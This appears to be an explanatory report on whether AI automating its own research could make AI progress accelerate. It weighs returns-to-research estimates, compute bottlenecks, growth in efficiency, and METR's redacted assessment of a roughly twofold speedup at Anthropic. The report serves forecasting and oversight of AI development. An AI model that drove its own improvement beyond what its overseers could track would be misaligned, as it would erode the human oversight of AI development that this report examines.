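To estimate μ, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, and there is no public data on this. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far each is automated, but it published only the totals. So he uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer, and estimates how working time is spread across tasks of different lengths.

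In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so a human share of 10% would fall to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. Even in the strictest case, with a σ of 0, the ceiling on research output would rise from 10 times the original level to 25 times and then to about 60.

In the data Tadepalli uses, time horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 on, but he attributes less than half of that growth to software. If software progress continued at the same rate without more chips, each doubling would take a little over nine months.

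He estimates the left side of the second condition at 3.45, well above the required 1. With a σ of 0 it would still be about 1.35, so weak links alone would not prevent acceleration if the human share shrinks as fast as he estimates. At the lower end of his range, a doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Combined with a σ of 0, that gives a value of about 0.5, and people would eventually hold progress back.

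Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The human share shrank fast enough in 85% of the simulations, but automated researchers became cheaper fast enough in only 56%. Both conditions held in 49%. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data is too weak and comes from past AI development.

In most of these simulations, the cost of running AI is therefore a tighter limit than the tasks left to people. This result depends on measuring a task's difficulty only by its length. An experienced researcher might take five minutes to see that a project is hopeless, and in this model AI would have taken over that decision long ago. If the tasks that resist automation are short but need unusual judgement, the share of work left to people shrinks more slowly than growing time horizons suggest.

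Another simplification works in the opposite direction. Tadepalli treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just more efficient at a task it could already do. He notes that this leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which other forecasters consider important.

### Acceleration on tasks that computers can check

AI might also speed up its own development without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. If narrow capabilities feed back into research strongly enough, algorithmic efficiency accelerates even when broad capabilities hardly improve.

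Lambert doubts that narrow gains would produce much better models. If they don't, the feedback loop itself would be weaker. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the loop stays strong but the gains don't spread.

Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling makes AI better than people at improving algorithms, but a lack of data holds back its other practical skills. They point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The effects would still reach well beyond AI research, because much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check. Progress on easy-to-check tasks might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

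An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how a large gain on a checkable problem can fail to carry over. AI agents looked for ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

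Successes like this can also make AI's contribution look larger than it is. METR (2026) notes that AI's successes on optimisation problems are more likely to be reported than its failures, and that they are hard to compare with human effort. Even METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled concerned well-defined tasks, and Lorica writes that it's unclear how well the evidence applies to more complex work.

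### Progress in spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of building a model much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can make progress accelerate for a while and then slow down. In their example, the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes. If AI improves only one, that process soon costs almost nothing and the other makes up nearly all of the total.

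Suppose two processes each initially use 50 units of compute, and human researchers had been halving the compute needed for each every year. AI then begins to cut the compute needed for the second process tenfold a year, while the compute needed for the first keeps halving each year.

| Year | First process | Second process | Total compute | Efficiency gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
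| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 3.3-fold |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 2.3-fold |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0.05 | 6.3 | 2.1-fold |

The yearly gain jumps from twofold to 3.3-fold, then falls almost back to twofold by the third year, even though AI is still improving the second process just as fast. The company keeps the efficiency it gained during the spurt.

A spurt can also end because a process has little room left to improve. If a company's code uses 50% of what its chips can do, even perfect code could only double that. Other methods have improved by factors of ten or more and may keep improving that much.

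Progress would speed up again if AI learned to help with the first process. A series of such spurts could look much like steady acceleration from outside, and a doubling measured over a few months, such as the one at Anthropic, could be the start of a single spurt or of something more lasting. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want researchers to record which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. They expect the largest gains where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. If AI began to speed up architecture research just as much, a temporary spurt would be a less likely explanation.

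## Whether each further discovery costs more effort

Even if AI learned to help with every part of research, progress could slow because each discovery took more effort than the last. People who expect this often combine two claims. One is that ideas get harder to find, which would slow down researchers of any ability, so a field must keep adding researchers just to improve at the same rate. The other is that researchers gain less and less from being more intelligent, because they still have to wait for experiments, data and other people. This could slow them down even in a field full of easy ideas.

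### Harder ideas can still bring high returns

The best-known evidence on whether discoveries get harder comes from industries older than AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in several of these industries. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and that research was becoming less productive in every area they studied.

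Even so, the returns to chip research were high. Density doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly 20 times in four decades, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with almost five doublings of density, which puts the returns near 5. Eth and Davidson of Forethought give a similar figure for the chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though they say it may be too high.

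Returns to research were much lower in the American economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year and research effort by about 5.2%, so the returns were about 0.27. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a feedback loop with returns of 5 would accelerate, while one with returns of 0.27 would slow down. The outcome for AI therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

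Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-examined data on the American economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that 67 years of data provide little more information than three independent years would about the separate effects of research effort and rising difficulty. The paper's tests could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. This doesn't show that research was useless, but estimating its returns requires assuming that the researchers being counted caused the growth.

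### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to research for five kinds of software. The last column shows a simple estimate, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% range | Simple division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.5 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.5 |
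| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.2 |

Chess has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. (The range for chess in the table comes from their standard error.) The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4. When they fitted the Jones equation to the whole record, with random jumps added, their estimate was about a third of that.

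Simple division is accurate only when growth is steady. In the fitted model, 23% more tests a year can sustain only about 19% efficiency growth, so the 55% was a temporary burst. If recent AI progress has also been a burst, estimates for AI that use simple division would be too high.

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure per field for the total improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting people who had published papers, and they warn that the results depend on whom they count. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 100 of them at the leading companies. If those companies hire another 100 people from outside the field, their research staff doubles but the field grows by only 1%. Someone who counts only the companies' staff would then estimate much lower returns to research effort from the same progress.

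Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimate for computer vision to apply to AI research in general. They thought returns might be up to twice as high with other improvements included, such as post-training and ways to make models think faster. New abilities that efficiency measures don't capture might double the figure again. They also divided the typical improvement in algorithms of all kinds, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. Their best guess was between 1 and 4.

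They then roughly halved it, to between 0.5 and 2, for a company with a fixed stock of chips. Past researchers kept getting more computing power, and each new scale may have brought new easy ideas that worked only at that scale. The doublings and the halving are judgements rather than measurements. Progress would accelerate if the value were above 1 and fizzle out if it were below 1, so the final range doesn't favour either outcome.

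### What counts as efficiency and effort

For AI itself, the answer depends on what the calculation includes. If efficiency and effort each grow by a fixed factor every year, then:

returns to research = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of effort)

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the returns each combination implies, with 2.5-fold as the middle value for staff growth.

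| What the efficiency estimate covers | Yearly efficiency growth | Returns if effort grows 2.5-fold, like staff | Returns if effort grows 3.3-fold, like chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.4 | 1.05 |
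| All of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.5 | 1.9 |

If efficiency triples each year, progress accelerates on its own when research effort is measured in staff, but gradually slows when it is measured in chips. Assuming AI does all the research, its research effort doubles whenever efficiency does, and extra researchers don't make one another less productive, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes about a third as long as the first with returns of 1.2, 1.7 times as long with returns of 0.92, and a twentieth as long with returns of 1.9.

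Research uses both staff and computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a third of the money goes on salaries and the rest on computing power, 2.5-fold growth in staff and 3.3-fold growth in computing power combine to almost exactly threefold growth. With efficiency also tripling, the returns come out at 1, which is the dividing line.

There is a good case for using a higher efficiency figure, because a threefold gain in pretraining leaves out gains from post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds a further threefold gain each year. The two gains multiply to ninefold a year, close to the tenfold that Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates for all of training.

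But a calculation that includes the gains from post-training should also include the effort behind them. Developers now spend heavily on expert-written training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and hardly any figures for this spending are public. If total effort grew fivefold a year with this spending included, a tenfold efficiency gain would imply returns of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

Even returns of 1.9 might not sustain acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu's condition requires returns above 2 if labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour grows. The requirement would be lower if, as Davidson replies, better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need.

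### What further intelligence is worth

None of these estimates measures how much a researcher gains from being more intelligent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to pilots, because an air force gains little from hiring more pilots once it runs out of planes. He proposes asking what a task needs besides intelligence, and which of those things run short when intelligence is very high.

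*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he names. Experiments take time, some problems need data nobody has yet, some systems are too complex to predict, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws rule some things out.

Despite the limits he describes, Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of discoveries into 5 to 10. He applies those limits mainly to science outside AI. He writes that AI will probably improve itself, but that this will have less effect than people imagine because other things will limit what the smarter systems can achieve. In the same passage, he expects that "AI will continue to get smarter quickly".

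Most of the limits he describes are weaker in AI research than in biology. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, but better methods can shorten a training run. MacAskill likewise expects AI to speed up computer science and mathematics more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. The limit on data is more similar in the two fields, since AI research also lacks good data for teaching judgement.

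Complexity is harder to assess. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If more of AI research were this predictable, a more intelligent researcher could skip many large experiments, but even a brilliant researcher has to run them when results from small experiments don't hold at larger scale.

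People can't slow AI research as directly as they can slow medicine, because a company doesn't need a regulator's approval to try a new training method. But they can still limit the supply of chips and electricity. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei kept his earlier definition of powerful AI as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. He thought it could be one or two years away, though possibly much further. In February he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected. He put the speedup from AI at Anthropic at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months before. By his estimates, returns have increased so far, although they could still diminish once AI is good at most of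 the work.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the value of intelligence using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, and research on how far running a model for longer can make up for less training. They infer that having a model one point higher on the index is as useful as having 16–35% more copies of the old one. The research on this tradeoff dates from 2023 and combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

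### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined both questions in a single test of whether AI progress could accelerate without more people or chips:

returns to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The first term covers how quickly ideas get harder to find, the second how much research gains from more capable AI, and the third how much the AI improves when methods get better. All three are elasticities. For small changes, each one gives the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

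They set the returns to research at 1 because efficiency and effort had both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they compared models' scores on the index with their training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points and multiplying it by ten raises the score by about 15. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as more compute.

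With those values, each extra point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

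At 9%, one extra point eventually adds about 0.56 of another through better research, which adds 0.32 more, and so on, for a total that approaches 2.3 points. AI then more than doubles the effect of any outside boost, but progress still depends on such boosts. Two months later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is compatible with this.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity. Experiments also need chips, so speeding up staff raises research output less than proportionally. If labour and chips matter equally, a fourfold labour speedup only doubles research effort, which gives about 4% a point.

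But recent gains may be much larger than the average. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10% in total, each of the last eight would have raised it by more than 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out that the loop will become self-sustaining in the near future.

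Later reports from Anthropic don't settle this. Cotra puts the labour speedup from its internal models at about 12-fold, which would be 17% a point over the same 16 points. But those models are newer than Opus 4.8 and probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the rate lower. Under her square rule, a 12-fold labour speedup is also equivalent to only about 3.5 times the research effort, or 8% a point over 16 points.

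The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. It rises to about 17% if returns are 0.92 instead of 1, and falls to 8% if they are 1.9. A tenfold yearly efficiency gain would therefore reverse the result, even with the productivity figures unchanged.

The slope of 6.5 could also be wrong. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer and to use better methods, so some of the benefit that a comparison across models attributes to compute may come from those methods. If the true slope were 4, the threshold would rise to 25%. Gundlach and colleagues also found that many methods work best at large scale. If so, better methods may not improve AI as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

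The calculation leaves out some feedback loops that could speed up progress. For example, more efficient inference lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, which could make progress accelerate even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this effect is currently weak. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors improved the result by about 1% for every $2,500 of labour, and their returns fell much more slowly.

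The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task. It also measures only what a company gains by spending more on the same model. A more intelligent model might find improvements that the old one would miss no matter how much the company spent.

A separate calculation shows how much of a company's research budget might have to go to running automated researchers for the condition to hold. If one point of capability is worth 35% more copies, at least half of research spending must go to running AI. If it is worth 16% more, even the whole budget would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share, but think it is still low.

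### How far efficiency can rise

How long returns to research can stay high also depends on how much room for improvement is left. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 factors of ten, with a range of 9 to 17. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

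They compare training a model with a person's lifetime of learning, as Davidson and Houlden's simulation does, but they use a larger model. They assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29 calculations to train, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times fewer.

They then add between 4 and 12 factors of ten for learning more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of their learning material is poor. Brains also have to fit biological constraints, and evolution found their design by blind search. These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't establish how much. The comparison also leaves out what evolution built into the brain before a person began to learn, so even the five factors of ten for matching human efficiency may be too many.

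If efficiency tripled every year, it would take 27 years to rise by 13 factors of ten, but progress could start slowing long before then. Suppose returns fall by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, and reach zero after 43 doublings, or 13 factors of ten. Returns that start at 1.2 would drop below 1 once efficiency had risen about 150-fold, while returns that start at 2 would do so only after a rise of about three-million-fold. The starting level of returns therefore matters at least as much as the limit.

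Better chips would add to this. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and calculate that other designs could improve about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Building more chips and powering them with solar energy collected on Earth could add another factor of 100,000. But these gains require new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

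Software could also reach a practical limit well before the physical one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every improvement in methods is useless without a matching amount of training compute. Automated researchers might then quickly design far better methods, but the company's models would stop improving until it had enough chips to train models with those methods.

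## What measurements inside AI companies show

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much faster AI companies' researchers work because of AI, and how much faster the companies' models improve as a result. Only the companies can observe these effects directly. They and the evaluator METR have been trying to measure both since 2025. The estimates have risen quickly, though the methods have also changed.

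### Timing programmers and asking them

In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the tools had cut it by 20%.

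The slowdown finding was soon outdated. In February, METR (2026) reported new data on later tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though either result could have been due to chance. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study.

The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters because nearly every later figure for the labour speedup is self-reported. The programmers in the first trial thought AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, when it had actually lengthened them by 19%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

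Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean above 3x. Commenters on *wunan's Shortform* cited METR's trial as a reason not to believe these figures. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

Redwood Research argued that a fourfold labour speedup would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without AI. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Staff could still have answered honestly, because much of a fourfold increase in a person's output can be work that wasn't worth doing before.

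Answers to a May survey by METR (2026) depended heavily on the wording of the question. At the median, participants said AI made them three times as fast, but they said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the multiplier for value was 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR had tentative reasons to think even these answers were too high, including that its own staff gave lower ones.

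Two rough corrections to Anthropic's fourfold figure give similar results. Dividing it by the 1.5 from the trial gives 2.7. If staff meant speed, and the gap between gains in speed and value was the same as in METR's survey, the corrected figure is between 1.9 and 2.7. Neither correction is reliable, because the people, tools and questions were different.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the labour speedup without using a survey. He started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day. Suppose writing code has a weight of one third in research, the rest of the work goes no faster, and the two combine with a σ of 1. Eight times as much code then gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research output. Kwa found a labour speedup of more than 2 under every model he tried, but this result depends on his assumption that each line of code was worth as much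 as before. That assumption conflicts with Anthropic's caveat about the eightfold figure, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

By Cotra's square rule, a labour speedup of 2 to 3 times would mean that methods improve 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast and overall progress is about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 was therefore reasonable on the evidence available in spring 2026.

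### What Anthropic told the public

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

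METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in the report, including its own tests of the model. Its more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that much of the case depended on unpublished material, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

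In its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

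The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it mattered because a doubling is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

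In September, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August. If people spent no time on that 26% and everything else took as long as before, the labour speedup would be only about 1.35 times (1/0.74). For a tenfold speedup, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. Most of any large speedup in August must therefore have come from Claude helping with work that people still led.

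The 26% is also a share of the work Anthropic does now. If a company uses cheap AI labour for many small jobs it would never have given to a person, the share of work that AI leads can rise without saving anyone much time.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks (including the scores of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

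Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points after October 2025 with how fast they had gained them from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
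| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its old rate. Most, but not all, of the team agreed on the overall judgement.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

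METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure of 1.4 could be misleading.

Anthropic's later, unreleased models stay close to the faster trend, which makes it much harder to argue that the company made one large step with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz writes that this argument was possible with public models alone, and that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A public release date would not have shown how long a model had already been helping with research.

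### How much of the doubling came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about that role.

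In the published interviews, staff gave different accounts of the speedup. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they had seen "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80%, AI mostly achieved this by helping human researchers.

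Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and did so. METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods improve, which would be the most useful data for testing the bottleneck arguments. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

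METR cautioned that even the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it might therefore not settle the matter.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also disclosed that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement for much of the central estimate, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

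Lorica and Mowshowitz report a finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns prevented further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding is evidence against a bottleneck that is already slowing Anthropic, but weaker evidence against one that takes effect later. For instance, with a σ of 0.83, a company whose labour speedup had just reached 10 might not notice that a ceiling lay ahead.

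### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speedup

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her inference, described earlier, starts from the share of past progress that came from chips. If c is that share and P is the progress speedup, then:

speedup in methods = (P − c) / (1 − c)

For a doubling of progress, this gives 3 if chips previously contributed half of the growth in effective compute, and 2.5 if they contributed a third. Applying Cotra's square rule and her allowance for easy ideas running out then gives a labour speedup of about 10.

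She notes that this "lines up surprisingly well" with the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff report from internal models. But that figure is an average from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave it little weight. Given how far programmers misjudged their own speed in 2025, the match could easily be a coincidence.

The square rule also assumes a σ of 1, so her labour figure isn't evidence that σ is 1. But the first step makes no assumption about σ, so it can be used as a test. Methods improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast would exceed the twofold ceiling that a σ of 0.5 implies with equal weights.

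The table applies both steps to the range of METR's estimates. The calculation assumes that chips contributed half of past growth, that experiment compute grew no faster than before, and that research output translates directly into better methods. It does not account for easy ideas gradually running out.

| Progress speedup | Speedup in methods | Labour speedup needed if σ = 1 | Labour speedup needed if σ = 0.5 |
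|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | Impossible |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | Impossible |

A σ of 0.5 is ruled out if AI makes progress more than 1.5 times as fast. METR's main estimate is above 1.5, and the bottom of its 95% interval is exactly 1.5. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in the rate of progress, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which still requires methods to improve 2.6 times as fast. But the estimate that includes all developers is 1.4, which is below 1.5. With a σ of 0.5, reaching 1.4 would take a ninefold labour speedup, which is not far from what Anthropic's staff report.

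A defender of strong compute bottlenecks could explain the measurements in other ways. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute could still have grown faster. AI may have helped researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Labour may also count for more than compute in research. At a σ of 0.5, raising labour's weight from a half to two thirds lifts the ceiling from 2 to 3.

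If the twelvefold figure were accurate, it would allow a rough estimate of σ. Twelve times the labour makes research 2.5 to 3 times as productive when σ is between about 0.7 and 0.83, which is at or below the bottom of the range Davidson considers most likely. If staff overestimated and the true figure was six, the same gain would require a σ between about 1 and 2. An overestimate would therefore weaken the case for compute bottlenecks, provided the progress estimate is right, because a smaller increase in labour would have produced the same gain.

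### Other explanations for the faster pace

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives the sceptical reading that best fits the public data. OpenAI's models began to gain points on the Epoch Capabilities Index about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same gain a year later from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than from coding agents.

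If AI labour had doubled the pace of improvement again, on top of the gain from reasoning models, nostalgebraist argues, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Epoch AI's April analysis found a similar pattern across the industry, where reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

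METR partly agrees, since it also thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the pace has stayed high. It thinks AI became the main cause during 2026, though its reasons are redacted. One Anthropic researcher it quotes favoured a different cause, which the company also redacted, leaving only the words "non-AI factor".

Another possibility is that Anthropic made a one-off gain by training a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead because it belonged to a new, larger tier of models, in which case progress could slow again once training compute returns to its usual trend.

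dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested a mixture of the two ideas by redrawing METR's graph. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, methods would be improving about twice as fast, almost exactly at the ceiling for a σ of 0.5. dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached a doubling, which would mean it is still accelerating. The graph has too few points, with too much error in each, to separate these possibilities.

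The index may also be misleading. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the index's benchmarks. METR lists overfitting to benchmarks and an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 as reasons its estimate could be too high. Both would affect an index of well-specified tasks more than they would affect the research itself. But METR also thinks the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate if full automation is closer than it appears.

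### A different picture at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' daily work than Anthropic has, and its figures suggest a smaller effect. By September 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends a night on a failed idea adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

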